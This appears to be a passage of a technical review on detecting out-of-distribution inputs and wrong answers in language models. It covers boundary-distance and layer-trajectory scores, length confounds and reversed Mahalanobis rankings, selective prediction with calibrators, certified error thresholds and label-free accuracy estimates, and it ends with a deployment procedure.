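Most inputs to a classifier have one correct label, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose it gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, although all three give the same correct answer.

Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers can help detect wrong answers to short factual questions. It works less well for reasoning, because correct solutions can follow different steps. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested one such method, semantic entropy, on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to commonsense and mathematics questions. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.606 and 0.647, below that of perplexity on all three datasets. They used only three samples per question, so these results may understate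 how well the method can perform.

They adapted two OOD scores that need only one answer. The better one measures how far the last-layer vector $z$ is from the point where the model would choose a different token. For the top token $a$ and an alternative $c$, with output weights $w$ and biases $b$, the distance is

$$D(z,c) = \frac{\bigl|(w_a - w_c)^\top z + b_a - b_c\bigr|}{\lVert w_a - w_c\rVert}$$

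The score divides this by the distance of $z$ from the average training vector, then averages it over likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. These are its AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Model and score | Commonsense questions | School mathematics | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, boundary distance | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
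| Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, boundary distance | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The numerator of $D$ is the difference between two logits, so despite its name, the score is closer to a confidence measure than a distance from reference data. Its success supports the view that doubt about the answer predicts errors better than such a distance does. But even at the highest AUROC in the table, 0.782, a wrong answer looks more certain than a right one in about a fifth of pairs. The advantage can also shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

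### One answer to many questions

In mathematics, by contrast, very different questions can have the same answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this "pattern collapse" and give the example of $1+3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$, which both equal 4. When ID and OOD questions both lead to short strings of digits, a distance score based on the model's answers has little information for telling them apart.

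A set of algebra answers totaling 5,234 tokens had only 107 distinct tokens, so 98% were repeats. In 5,000 tokens of translated text, 63% were repeats.

Vectors for the questions aren't much better. A sentence encoder gave "2+3+4=?" a higher cosine similarity to "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?" (0.83) than to "8-0+9=?" (0.65), apparently because it responds to shared symbols rather than to the kind of mathematics involved. In tests that used each of five mathematical fields in turn as the ID data, Mahalanobis distance on the questions was close to chance in nearly half of the comparisons. Using written-out solutions instead did not fix this.

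Their alternative uses the path that an answer's average vector takes through the model. At each layer $l$, they compute its Mahalanobis distance $f_l$ from the ID answers, then average the changes between layers:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lvert f_l - f_{l-1}\rvert$$

Suppose one answer has distances of 10, 12, 11 and 11 at successive layers, and another has 10, 16, 9 and 11. Both end at the same distance, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 5.

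They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on simple arithmetic word problems. The near-OOD data were other sets of word problems, and the far-OOD data were harder mathematics in five fields:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.601 | 0.787 |
| Perplexity | 0.594 | 0.856 |
| Mahalanobis, question vectors | 0.603 | 0.759 |
| Mahalanobis, answer vectors | 0.445 | 0.749 |
| TV | 0.926 | 0.988 |

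The TV score flagged 28.4% of ID questions when set to catch 95% of near-OOD questions (the reverse of the FPR95 convention used here). The ID test set had only 240 questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to ID answers settling in the last third of the layers while OOD answers keep changing. They also give a proof that pattern collapse makes paths more likely to differ, but it assumes that the vectors at different layers are independent. In a transformer, each layer starts from the previous layer's output, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

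The score was much worse at predicting errors than at telling the datasets apart. With Llama-2-7B, its rank correlation with correctness (Kendall's $\tau$) was about 0.16, although that was at least twice the figure for any older score. If $\tau$ includes the usual correction for ties and a share $p$ of the answers is right, it converts to an AUROC as follows:

$$\tau = (2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

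A $\tau$ of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 if half the answers are right, and 0.69 if one in ten is right. So a score that detects unfamiliar mathematics almost perfectly can still be poor at detecting wrong answers.

### Text length

Some apparent success at OOD detection comes from text length. Suppose 20% of normal messages and 80% of spam messages are long, the rest are short, and a score measures only whether a message is long. If we pair a random spam message with a random normal one, the spam message has the higher score 64% of the time and the two tie 32% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Among messages of the same length, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

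Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested for this effect by grouping texts of similar length and drawing equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. The table gives AUROCs before and after matching by length for several scores based on the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Input-D²H measures how widely a text's token vectors spread and how far they drift between layers. CED-1C compares a text with selected reference texts, and Input-TV adapts the TV score to input text. The last row shows the score Saghir mainly studies, a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine features that summarise how the model's internal state changes between layers.

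| Score | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched | Jailbreak prompts, all lengths | Jailbreak prompts, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Nine-feature distance | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

Before matching, the average spam message was 2.3 times as long as the average normal one, and Input-D²H looked like the best spam detector. Once the messages were matched for length, it was barely better than chance. The difference in length had hidden Input-TV's ability to detect spam, and its score rose from near chance to 0.805 after matching.

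Matching texts by length also changes which texts are in the test. For the nine-feature distance, only 30% of the spam data remained after matching, so the matched figures describe lengths at which both kinds of message are common. A real length difference can also be useful in deployment, but a team can measure it with a word count. Length matching would also be worthwhile for the tests that compared SST-2's short passages with long IMDB reviews.

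### When distance ranks texts backwards

After length matching, Saghir's nine-feature distance did worse than chance. On tweets held out from development, with ordinary tweets as the reference and hateful ones as OOD, its AUROC was 0.444, meaning that hateful tweets were closer to the reference than ordinary ones more often than not. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations with AI systems, the distance scored 0.457 and the classifier 0.656. The features contained some information about the difference, but the distance tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order.

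A short derivation explains how this can happen. Let $\mu$ be the centre of the reference data and $P$ the inverse covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis distance. For any group of texts $G$ with centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, write each vector's difference from the reference centre as

$$Z-\mu = (Z-\nu) + (\nu-\mu)$$

Squaring this with $P$ gives one term for each part and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because $Z-\nu$ does. The average of $(Z-\nu)^\top P\,(Z-\nu)$ is $\mathrm{tr}(PC)$, so

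$$\mathbb{E}_G\bigl[(Z-\mu)^\top P\,(Z-\mu)\bigr] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}}$$

An OOD group with a distant centre can still have a smaller average distance if its members lie close together.

For example, suppose ordinary tweets have nine independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their centre term is 0 and their spread term is 9. The centre of the hateful tweets is one standard deviation away along one feature, and each of their features has variance 0.7. Their average squared distance is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, which is less than 9, so on average they score as more normal than ordinary tweets. If both groups are Gaussian, the distance score has an AUROC of about 0.38. A linear classifier using only the feature whose mean differs has an AUROC of 0.78.

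The problem can be worse with more dimensions, because the spread term adds up over all of them. With 768 independent features, a 1% lower variance in each reduces the spread term by 7.7, which is enough to outweigh a centre 2.7 standard deviations away.

Saghir computed both terms for four tasks. The table gives the OOD value minus the ID value for each, on length-matched, held-out texts. The last column comes from an experiment that moved the OOD vectors towards or away from their own centre until the two groups had the same spread:

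| OOD texts | Centre | Spread | Total | Distance AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreak prompts | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

All four OOD groups had more distant centres than the ID texts. The score reversed for the two groups that were also much tighter. Equalising the spread raised both of their AUROCs above 0.5 but made spam detection worse, because spam's wider spread had been helping. The experiment requires labels and changes vectors rather than texts, so it explains the reversals but can't correct them in deployment. Reversing the score's direction doesn't solve this either, because developers need labelled examples to know when to do it.

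Averages also don't fully determine a ranking. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, equalising the spread made the average squared distance larger for toxic comments than for non-toxic ones, but the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488.

The extent of the reversal is uncertain. On the held-out ToxicChat data, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.374 to 0.540, which includes the chance level of 0.5, so that result alone does not establish a reversal. A first test on Civil Comments was also inconclusive (0.478), but a larger one confirmed the reversal, with an interval of 0.448 to 0.487. The reversal was clearer for ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.435 when non-ironic tweets were the reference. Four other language models showed largely the same pattern as Qwen3-0.6B on the original four tasks.

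The reversal did not replicate on ten further datasets. Five had AUROCs clearly above chance, including 0.687 for a change of news topic and 0.792 for a change of encyclopedia topic, and the other five were inconclusive. In another comparison, an ordinary nearest-neighbour score on last-layer vectors did better than the nine features on all six topic and intent datasets, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.681 on news topics. But on ToxicChat its AUROC was 0.302, an even stronger reversal.

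Saghir's results don't show how often a detector would rank book reviews as more typical than film reviews, because the confirmed reversals involve toxicity and irony rather than a change of source with the same labels. Developers can check for this without sentiment labels by computing the distances of some book reviews and some held-out film reviews of similar length. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the book reviews as more typical.

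## Finding the uncertain inputs in deployment

Selective prediction means answering only the inputs on which a model is confident enough and passing the rest to a person or another system. It needs a confidence score $c(x)$ and a threshold $\gamma$. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\gamma) = P(c(x)\ge\gamma), \qquad \text{risk}(\gamma) = P(\hat y\ne y \mid c(x)\ge\gamma)$$

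Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. For 1,000 invented book reviews, four points on the curve might be:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% |

A team that tolerates a 5% error rate could let the model answer 70% of these reviews. The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Drawing it requires labelled book reviews, and a threshold chosen on film reviews may give a very different error rate on book reviews.

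### Novel inputs and wrong answers

An OOD score can serve as the confidence score, with its sign reversed, but it works badly when most errors fall on familiar inputs. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 inputs come from a new domain, where the error rate is 25%, compared with 5% elsewhere. A detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones. If errors are independent of flags within each domain, the expected counts are:

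| Domain | Inputs | Errors | Flags | Errors among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 475 | 475 | 23.8 |
| New | 500 | 125 | 350 | 87.5 |
| Both | 10,000 | 600 | 825 | 111.3 |

The detector finds 70% of the new inputs but only about 111 of the 600 errors, or 19%. Withholding every flagged input lowers the error rate from 6% to 5.3%. Even a detector that flagged exactly the 500 new inputs would catch only 125 errors, because the other 475 are on familiar inputs.

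A score that ranks inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong would catch more errors with the same number of flags. If such a score had an AUROC of 0.8, and its values for right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, its 825 flags would catch about 220 errors. The detector's flags still help in deciding what to label, because the model gets 13.5% of the flagged inputs wrong, more than twice its overall error rate.

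### Question answering with a calibrator

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, an early study of this problem in language processing, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used BERT to find answers in a supplied passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

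The model's own probability predicted correctness poorly in the mixture because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At a probability of about 0.6, the model was right on roughly 80% of SQuAD questions and 45% of the others. With a single threshold for both, the system answers too many questions from the new domain.

Their remedy was a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's top five probabilities. They assumed that developers have no data from the domain they will meet, the "unknown" domain, but do have 2,000 labelled examples from some other, "known" domain. The calibrator's data came half from SQuAD and half from the known domain. The table averages all 20 pairings of known and unknown domains:

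| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of non-SQuAD questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Model's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Model's probability, after also training the model on the known domain | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD data only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

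The top row is direct evidence that detecting novel inputs and predicting errors are different tasks. Kamath and colleagues gave the detector the same features, training examples and type of classifier as the calibrator, and changed only the training label, from whether the answer was right to whether the question came from SQuAD. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell by 18 points.

Information about the domain did help when the calibrator was trained to predict whether the model was correct. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, and removing it from the calibrator lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. The calibrator helped most when the known and unknown domains were similar, such as two datasets with passages from web pages.

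They also ran the model 30 times with dropout. Averaging the probability over the runs gave 57.5% coverage, slightly better than the calibrator, but took 30 times the computation. Using the variance of the probability, a direct measure of disagreement between the runs, gave only 24.5%.

A system can be 80% accurate overall but much less accurate in the new domain. At that setting, the system with the calibrator was right on 89% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 60% of those it answered from the new domain. Users who ask only new-domain questions would get wrong answers about twice as often as the 80% target implies.

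### Combining novelty with perplexity

Novelty is a more useful signal of uncertainty when new inputs are common and much harder for the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studies a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles and an English-to-French translation model. Its OOD score extends relative Mahalanobis distance to generated text. For summaries, the score is the distance of the output's vector from the vectors of the BBC reference summaries, minus its distance from the vectors of summaries the model wrote for general web pages.

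Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources: the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail, Reddit, and casual dialogues. The next table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that higher is better:

| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| OOD score | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

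The OOD score barely predicts which BBC summaries are good. It does well on the mixture because three quarters of the summaries are OOD and summary quality varies by source. Perplexity is instead weak on OOD inputs, and its correlation with the ratings falls to 0.068 on the dialogues.

To combine perplexity with the OOD score, Ren and colleagues ranked all the texts by each score and added the percentile ranks. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for the OOD score gets 120, so the system withholds it before one at the 60th and 20th, which gets 80. The system withheld Reddit posts and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the CNN and BBC articles until it was withholding more than 30% of the texts.

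In translation, the combination also correlated better than perplexity, at 0.361 against 0.286. The OOD score alone was better for choosing which texts to withhold only when the system withheld more than about 65% of them. Legal documents had an AUROC of 0.389 on one version of the score, which means they tended to look more familiar than the reference texts. This did no harm, because the model translated them well.

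### Certified thresholds

These two studies measure risk at a threshold but don't guarantee it. Work from 2026 adds a certificate, a statistical guarantee that the error rate among answered inputs is at most some target $\alpha$. Suppose that a system answers $n$ labelled examples at a fixed threshold and gets $E$ wrong. It passes if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

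The left side is the probability of so few errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false certificate. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, a system that makes no errors needs at least 29 answered examples, since $0.9^{29} = 0.047$. With 179 examples, it may get up to 11 wrong.

A safe system can fail the test through bad luck. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples give a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance. Certifying several groups at once takes more examples because $\delta$ is divided among them. Each group needs 287 examples if there are five groups and 450 if there are fifty. The margin between the true error rate and the target has a much larger effect than the number of groups. With fifty groups and a true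 error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407 examples.

Merging groups reduces the penalty, but a team has to choose the groups before it sees the labels used for certification. In simulations, when Priye and colleagues used separate planning data to choose merges, coverage was on average 6 percentage points higher than with merges that only equalised group sizes. Compared with a stronger baseline that tried random orders, the average gain was 2 points and the median gain was zero.

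Learn-then-Test extends the certificate to a choice among thresholds. It tests them in order from strictest to most permissive and stops at the first failure. It can end on an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and later inputs come from the same distribution.

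Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 language models to choose from a list of options, then certified thresholds for a 10% error rate using familiar data and two "proxy" shifts. The test data covered nine other shifts, including bank customers' questions, financial tweets and exam questions. With three training runs there were 27 tests per model, and the table counts those in which the error rate exceeded 10%:

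| Rule for answering | Coverage, 0.6B model | Tests over 10% | Coverage, 4B model | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, certified | 43.4% | 15 | 55.5% | 5 |
| Learned risk score, certified | 37.9% | 5 | 55.8% | 3 |
| Learned risk score, stricter threshold | 35.0% | 3 | 52.0% | 2 |
| Conformal set contains one label | 53.6% | 14 | 73.8% | 9 |

The learned risk score predicts errors from the entropy, the top probability, the margin between the top two options and the number of options. It ranked errors about as well as the top probability alone. It likely helps by making scores comparable between tasks, since a probability of 0.5 means something different with 77 options than with two. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator corrected a similar mismatch between domains.

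The "stricter threshold" rule certifies one threshold on familiar data and another on the proxy shifts, then applies the stricter one to everything. Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The conformal sets' failures here are unsurprising, because these sets control a different quantity, which is how often the set contains the right label. Failure counts also have to be read alongside coverage, since at a 5% target several rules had no failures on the smaller model because the model answered nothing under them.

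The same study measured novelty as each input's nearest-neighbour distance from the reference data and compared it with error. A running total of this distance detected 97% to 98% of streams that switched completely to a new domain, after about a dozen inputs. But a risk score built only on such distances separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some distant inputs were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to exam questions, which resembled the familiar data.

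### Refusing to certify

A certificate of low risk can be useless if the system withholds nearly every prediction. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues therefore issue a certificate only if the system meets both a risk limit and a minimum coverage. Their method estimates risk from labelled examples from the original domain, reweighted by density ratios, and coverage from unlabelled examples from the new domain.

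In 1,000 trials for each of two language models, the method never certified that the model could move from Wikipedia questions to news questions and still answer at least 60% with at most 10% wrong. Labels for the news questions, which the method had not used, supported this result. At a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could answer an estimated 5% of the news questions at most, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21%. A simpler rule that ignored sampling error approved Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of trials, with an actual error rate of 28%.

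The risk test can fail because the shift is large, the model is weak or there are too few labels, so a refusal doesn't measure the size of the shift. In one simulation, the method needed about a million examples to certify reliably, 64 times as many as a version given the true density ratios. The method also assumes covariate shift and a density ratio that is constant within groups of inputs chosen in advance. When Liu and colleagues broke the second assumption, the method issued false certificates.

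### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new domain are expensive, so several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It picks the threshold $t$ at which the share of original-domain inputs with lower confidence equals the known error rate there, then applies $t$ to the new inputs:

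$$P_{\text{train}}(c(x)<t) = \text{error}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{deploy}} = P_{\text{deploy}}(c(x)<t)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of held-out film reviews wrong, and its confidence is below 0.70 on 5% of all the held-out reviews. If its confidence is below 0.70 on 12% of book reviews, ATC estimates 88% accuracy on books. With two labels, applying the same temperature to both datasets doesn't change the estimate, so uniform overconfidence doesn't affect it. Across a range of image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

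ATC overestimates accuracy when the classifier makes errors with high confidence in the new domain. If the classifier gets 40% of poetry reviews right but only 12% of the reviews fall below the threshold, ATC estimates 88% accuracy. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift. The unlabelled inputs determine accuracy only if the original data and some assumption about the shift together determine $P(Y\mid X)$ in the new domain.

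An example shows why. Half of all film reviews are positive, and 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones contain praise. A classifier that labels every review with praise as positive is wrong on 20% of them. On the book site, 78% of reviews contain praise. There are two explanations:

- Under label shift, 80% of book reviews are positive, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14%.
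- Under covariate shift, 25% of reviews with praise are still negative and 12.5% of those without it are still positive. The error rate is 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 22%.

Both explanations fit the labelled film reviews and the unlabelled book reviews perfectly, so choosing between them requires labels from the book site or outside knowledge.

Developers can also estimate the error rate by fine-tuning two versions of a model with different random seeds and measuring how often the versions disagree. Suppose that 80% of possible versions call a certain kind of review positive. Two random versions then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of such reviews. If 80% of the reviews really are positive, a random version is also wrong on 32% of them. If only 60% are positive, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

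The method therefore requires the versions' votes to be calibrated in the new domain. Garg and colleagues object that models calibrated on the original domain usually aren't calibrated on others. Versions that share a base model can also agree on a wrong answer. Either estimate can help a team decide which batch to label first, but a reassuring estimate doesn't justify skipping labelling.

### A procedure for deployment

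The evidence supports using OOD scores to decide where to look and labels to decide what to trust. A team could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the reference data.** Set aside labelled examples from the fine-tuning distribution that the model did not train on. Store their scores, lengths and predicted labels.
2. **Test whether batches differ.** Compare each batch with the reference using perplexities and pre-trained vectors, and also compare how often the model predicts each label. In Saeed and colleagues' streams, the predicted labels revealed 95% to 99% of changes in class proportions, while tests on confidence or vectors found at most 1%. The label test's false alarm rate was 6% to 10%, slightly above the intended 5%.
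3. **Score each input in several ways.** Use confidence to look for errors, perplexity or pre-trained distance for a change of source or style, and fine-tuned distance for new classes. Keep the scores separate, so that each flag indicates what kind of shift to check for.
4. **Group the flagged inputs.** Sort them by the score that flagged them, by known facts such as source and date, or by clusters of pre-trained vectors. A few large groups are better than many small ones, because each needs its own labels.
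5. **Label a random sample from every group and from the unflagged inputs.** Choosing the oddest examples in a group would make its estimate unrepresentative.
6. **Estimate the uncertainty gap in each group,** along with its margin of error.
7. **Abstain, recalibrate or collect training data,** depending on what the labels show.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, suppose that clustering separates the 350 flagged inputs from the new domain from the 475 familiar ones. The team labels 500 inputs and gets typical results:

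| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Wrong | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new domain | 350 | 100 | 25 | 75.0% | 93.0% | 18.0 ± 8.5 |
| Flagged, familiar | 475 | 100 | 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0 ± 4.3 |
| Unflagged | 9,175 | 300 | 16 | 94.7% | 95.5% | 0.8 ± 2.5 |

The new domain has a clear gap, and the other groups do not. Multiplying each group's size by its error rate gives an estimated total of about 600 ± 240 errors, of which 489 are unflagged. A team that labelled only flagged inputs would miss about four fifths of them. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the total comes from the unflagged group. Extra labels should go to that group if the aim is to estimate the overall error rate, and to the new domain if the aim is to reduce it.

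The unflagged group also contains 150 inputs from the new domain, but a random sample of 300 will include only about five of them. The team can train a small classifier on the new-domain inputs it has already found and use it to search for the rest.

Abstaining is the right response when none of the labels fits, or when confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within the group. In Saeed and colleagues' tests on bank questions and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in, so no confidence threshold could have selected many answers that were safe to accept.

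Recalibration suits a group whose confidence scores rank answers well but are too high. Fitting a temperature to the group's labelled sample lowers its scores relative to the other groups, so that an answer scoring at the threshold has a more similar chance of being correct in every group. The team should check the result on labels not used for fitting.

If the new domain is permanent, training the model on it is usually the better choice. With 2,000 labelled examples from the test domain, Kamath and colleagues got a better risk-coverage curve by training the question-answering model on them than by training a calibrator. Saeed and colleagues' smaller model started with 18% accuracy on bank questions. Training on 75 labelled examples did not improve it enough to pass their check on held-out data, but training on 150 raised accuracy to 40%, and training on 300 raised it to 47%.

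Training changes the scores, so the team must set its thresholds again. After adapting the smaller model to several new domains, Saeed and colleagues recertified it with 160 labelled examples per domain and a 10% target. On the original tasks, its error rate among answered inputs was 11.6%.
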